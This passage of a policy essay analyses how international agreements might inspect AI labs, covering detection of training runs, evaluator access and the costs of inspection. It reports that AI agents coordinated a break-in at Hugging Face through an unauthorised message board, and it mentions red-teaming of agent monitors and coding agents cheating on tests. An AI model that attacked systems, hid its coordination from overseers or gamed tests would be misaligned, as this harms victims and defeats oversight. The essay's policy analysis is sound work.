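Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, and the researcher's own government could send someone to attend. The draft also permits embedding auditors in high-risk organisations and tracking where former AI researchers live and work. Whistleblowers would get asylum and protection from retaliation, and no confidentiality contract could stop them from reporting a violation.

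Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people are involved. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the number of people critical to frontier models is in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with the 5,000, but not with everyone who might invent a better training method.

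Inspectors could also visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. The council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, to which the draft gives a large role.

### Three projects and the signs they leave

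The two proposals differ most in how they treat small projects. Suppose a company starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP, one of its researchers tests a new training method on eight chips for a day, and two programmers with no connection to the company write a harness for a model with published weights.

| Project | Signs it leaves | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Chip purchases, buildings, electricity use, computing logs, code, many people's messages | Chipmakers, power companies, intelligence services, inspectors, staff |
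| Small algorithm experiment | One job among thousands, some code, a few messages, a page of results | Inspectors who look for it, close colleagues |
| Outsiders' harness | Text files, software and a small computing bill | The programmers and perhaps a cloud provider, until they publish it |

#### The large run

Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for 16 chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take three months on about 13,000 H100s. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, so a foreign government would have a good chance of knowing about a data centre large enough for this run, but it would not know from outside what the chips were doing. Today's training moves much more data between chips than serving customers does, so inspectors could use network measurements to tell the two apart. The measurements would be less useful for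 reinforcement learning, which looks more like serving customers.

An inspector inside the company could identify the run directly, because it would appear near the top of any list of jobs sorted by computing power and dozens of people would be discussing it. Both proposals would probably detect this project.

#### The small experiment

Suppose a researcher looking for a better way to train general-purpose models runs an experiment on eight H100s for a day. The experiment performs about 7 × 10^20 operations, far below the 10^22 at which the draft requires permission, so it would be legal as a training run. It might still be banned as research because of its purpose, which inspectors would have to know and couldn't learn by measuring computing power.

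Whole-lab inspectors could learn a job's purpose from the code and messages, but they plan to start with the largest jobs. If a company's 2,000 researchers each start five jobs a day, inspectors would have 10,000 jobs a day to check. An inspector who spent ten minutes on each would get through 48 a day, so the company would need more than 200 inspectors. If AI agents read everything first and passed on 1%, two or three inspectors could manage, but the inspection would then depend on how well the agents judged what counts as forbidden research.

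The draft would also have inspectors read the training code for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An unfamiliar method in that code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Inspectors could catch a useful discovery this way months or years after it was made, when the company tried to apply it at a larger scale, but by then it might have spread.

Small experiments are even harder to find outside the companies, unless the researchers publish them, as contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun do. A ban would stop most law-abiding people from doing this work, but it would also end the publications that let governments see who is working on what.

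#### The harness

Whole-lab inspection covers frontier companies, so it wouldn't reach the two programmers. It could cover a harness that a company's own engineers wrote for AI research, because the code and test results would be in the company's files. If the company copied the two programmers' harness, inspectors could see that too.

The draft is unclear about whether it would restrict the harness. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, and its article on research refers to improvements in training. But the commentary says that a ban would need to cover better inference algorithms. A harness that only adds a search tool would probably be legal, but one that uses a new way of choosing among hundreds of answers might not be, and the technical body would have to decide.

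The programmers could also train a small model to gain the harness's benefits, as Ye and colleagues did. Even if each of the 1,269 records in that experiment contained 100,000 tokens, training a 9-billion-parameter model on them twice would take roughly 10^19 FLOP, about a thousandth of the amount at which the draft requires permission.

The draft would restrain this work indirectly, by stopping the supply of better models. The programmers could keep improving the harness, but only with models from before the agreement, so progress on any one kind of work would probably slow.

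A more serious problem arises if an existing model can do AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment looks out of date, since Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its own research AI does. Whole-lab inspection has an advantage here because its limits apply directly to the work agents do inside the companies.

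### What outsiders could inspect in 2026

No company has accepted anything like whole-lab inspection, but some gave outside evaluators substantial access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly it was improving. Each company approved what METR could disclose about it.

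METR and Redwood Research had deeper access to OpenAI that summer. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe three weeks with access to the company's codebase, internal documents and the settings of the system that monitors its agents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their main tasks was to estimate how much of the agents' computing the system covered. Inspectors of a whole lab would have to start with the same task, because they would depend on the company's own records.

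Three outsiders, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood, also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. They studied how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators inside companies to have the same access as employees.

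Sam Altman promised that kind of access on 12 September. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
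- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model, its practice attempts and monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire is to study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot gives Transluce much less access than an employee has. Transluce can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive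 the full findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent a firm conclusion (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

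These evaluators look for dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards. They don't check whether a company has kept a promise to slow down, and they can't order it to stop anything. METR's work on the reinforcement learning run is the closest to what a pacing inspector would do with a large project. None of the November pilots is a search for small algorithm experiments.

An agreement with China would also start with less experience of working with AI companies there. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no company involvement in METR's assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whereas METR assessed the American models in partnership with their developers.

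#### Britain's proposed compact

All this access depends on the companies' consent. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree on independent checks as part of a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude while it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.

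That leaves open who would choose the experts, what they could see and whether they could stop anything. The guardrails also don't limit the pace of development. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until countries agree, Britain is offering AISI's help with evaluations and asking companies to be open. It doesn't plan to pass its own law before other countries act, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

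### The costs of looking inside

Inspectors with enough access to find a small experiment can also read almost everything else at the company. Inspecting a whole lab would expose employees' messages, and possibly their keystrokes, to a foreign government. The MIRI draft would let officials track researchers who had broken no law. Choussat and Khoja reply that banks and nuclear plants already accept inspectors who question staff, but those inspectors don't usually report to a rival power. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres, but other countries might see that as unfair or suspicious.

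Choussat and Khoja take the objection about trade secrets most seriously. They answer that AI companies are already bad at keeping secrets. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss discoveries in company-wide chats, and spies can bribe employees or break into networks. If one country raced ahead, its rival would therefore soon be using the same methods.

This argument is only partly convincing. Stolen information may arrive late and in pieces, whereas an inspector could legally read a company's whole codebase in the first week. The argument also gets weaker as companies improve their security, and if the agreement collapsed, neither country could take back what the other's inspectors had learned. A limit on large runs would make some secrets less valuable, because nobody could use them at full scale. It would not reduce the value of a better harness or a training trick that needs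 little computing power, and an inspector could remember either one. OpenAI insists on removing confidential details from reports by friendly nonprofits, so it would probably resist inspection by Chinese officials.

Restrictions on research would give a few officials a lot of power. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, while other countries would be bound by rules they had little part in writing. Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects who has power over AI today, and that the council could admit more members. Choussat and Khoja argue that modest intervention now would avoid much heavier emergency measures later. Their argument supports temporary inspections better than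 it supports research controls that might last for decades.

The draft would also forbid people to publish, teach or fund banned research. The United States has done something similar with nuclear weapons since 1946, when Congress made certain information secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. There are far more AI researchers than there were bomb designers, and much of their work is already public. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and want to keep the ban narrow, but see no other way to stop capabilities from improving.

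A narrow ban still needs a line between safety and capability research. A training method that stops a coding agent from cheating on its tests may also make it a better programmer. Choussat and Khoja would permit safety training and measure how any post-training changes a model's general abilities, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge the researchers' intentions. Measuring abilities would identify a model that became too capable, but it wouldn't work for an experiment whose main product is an idea. If a safety team found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the company would publish it under the AI Futures Project's plan, but the MIRI draft would probably make publishing it illegal.
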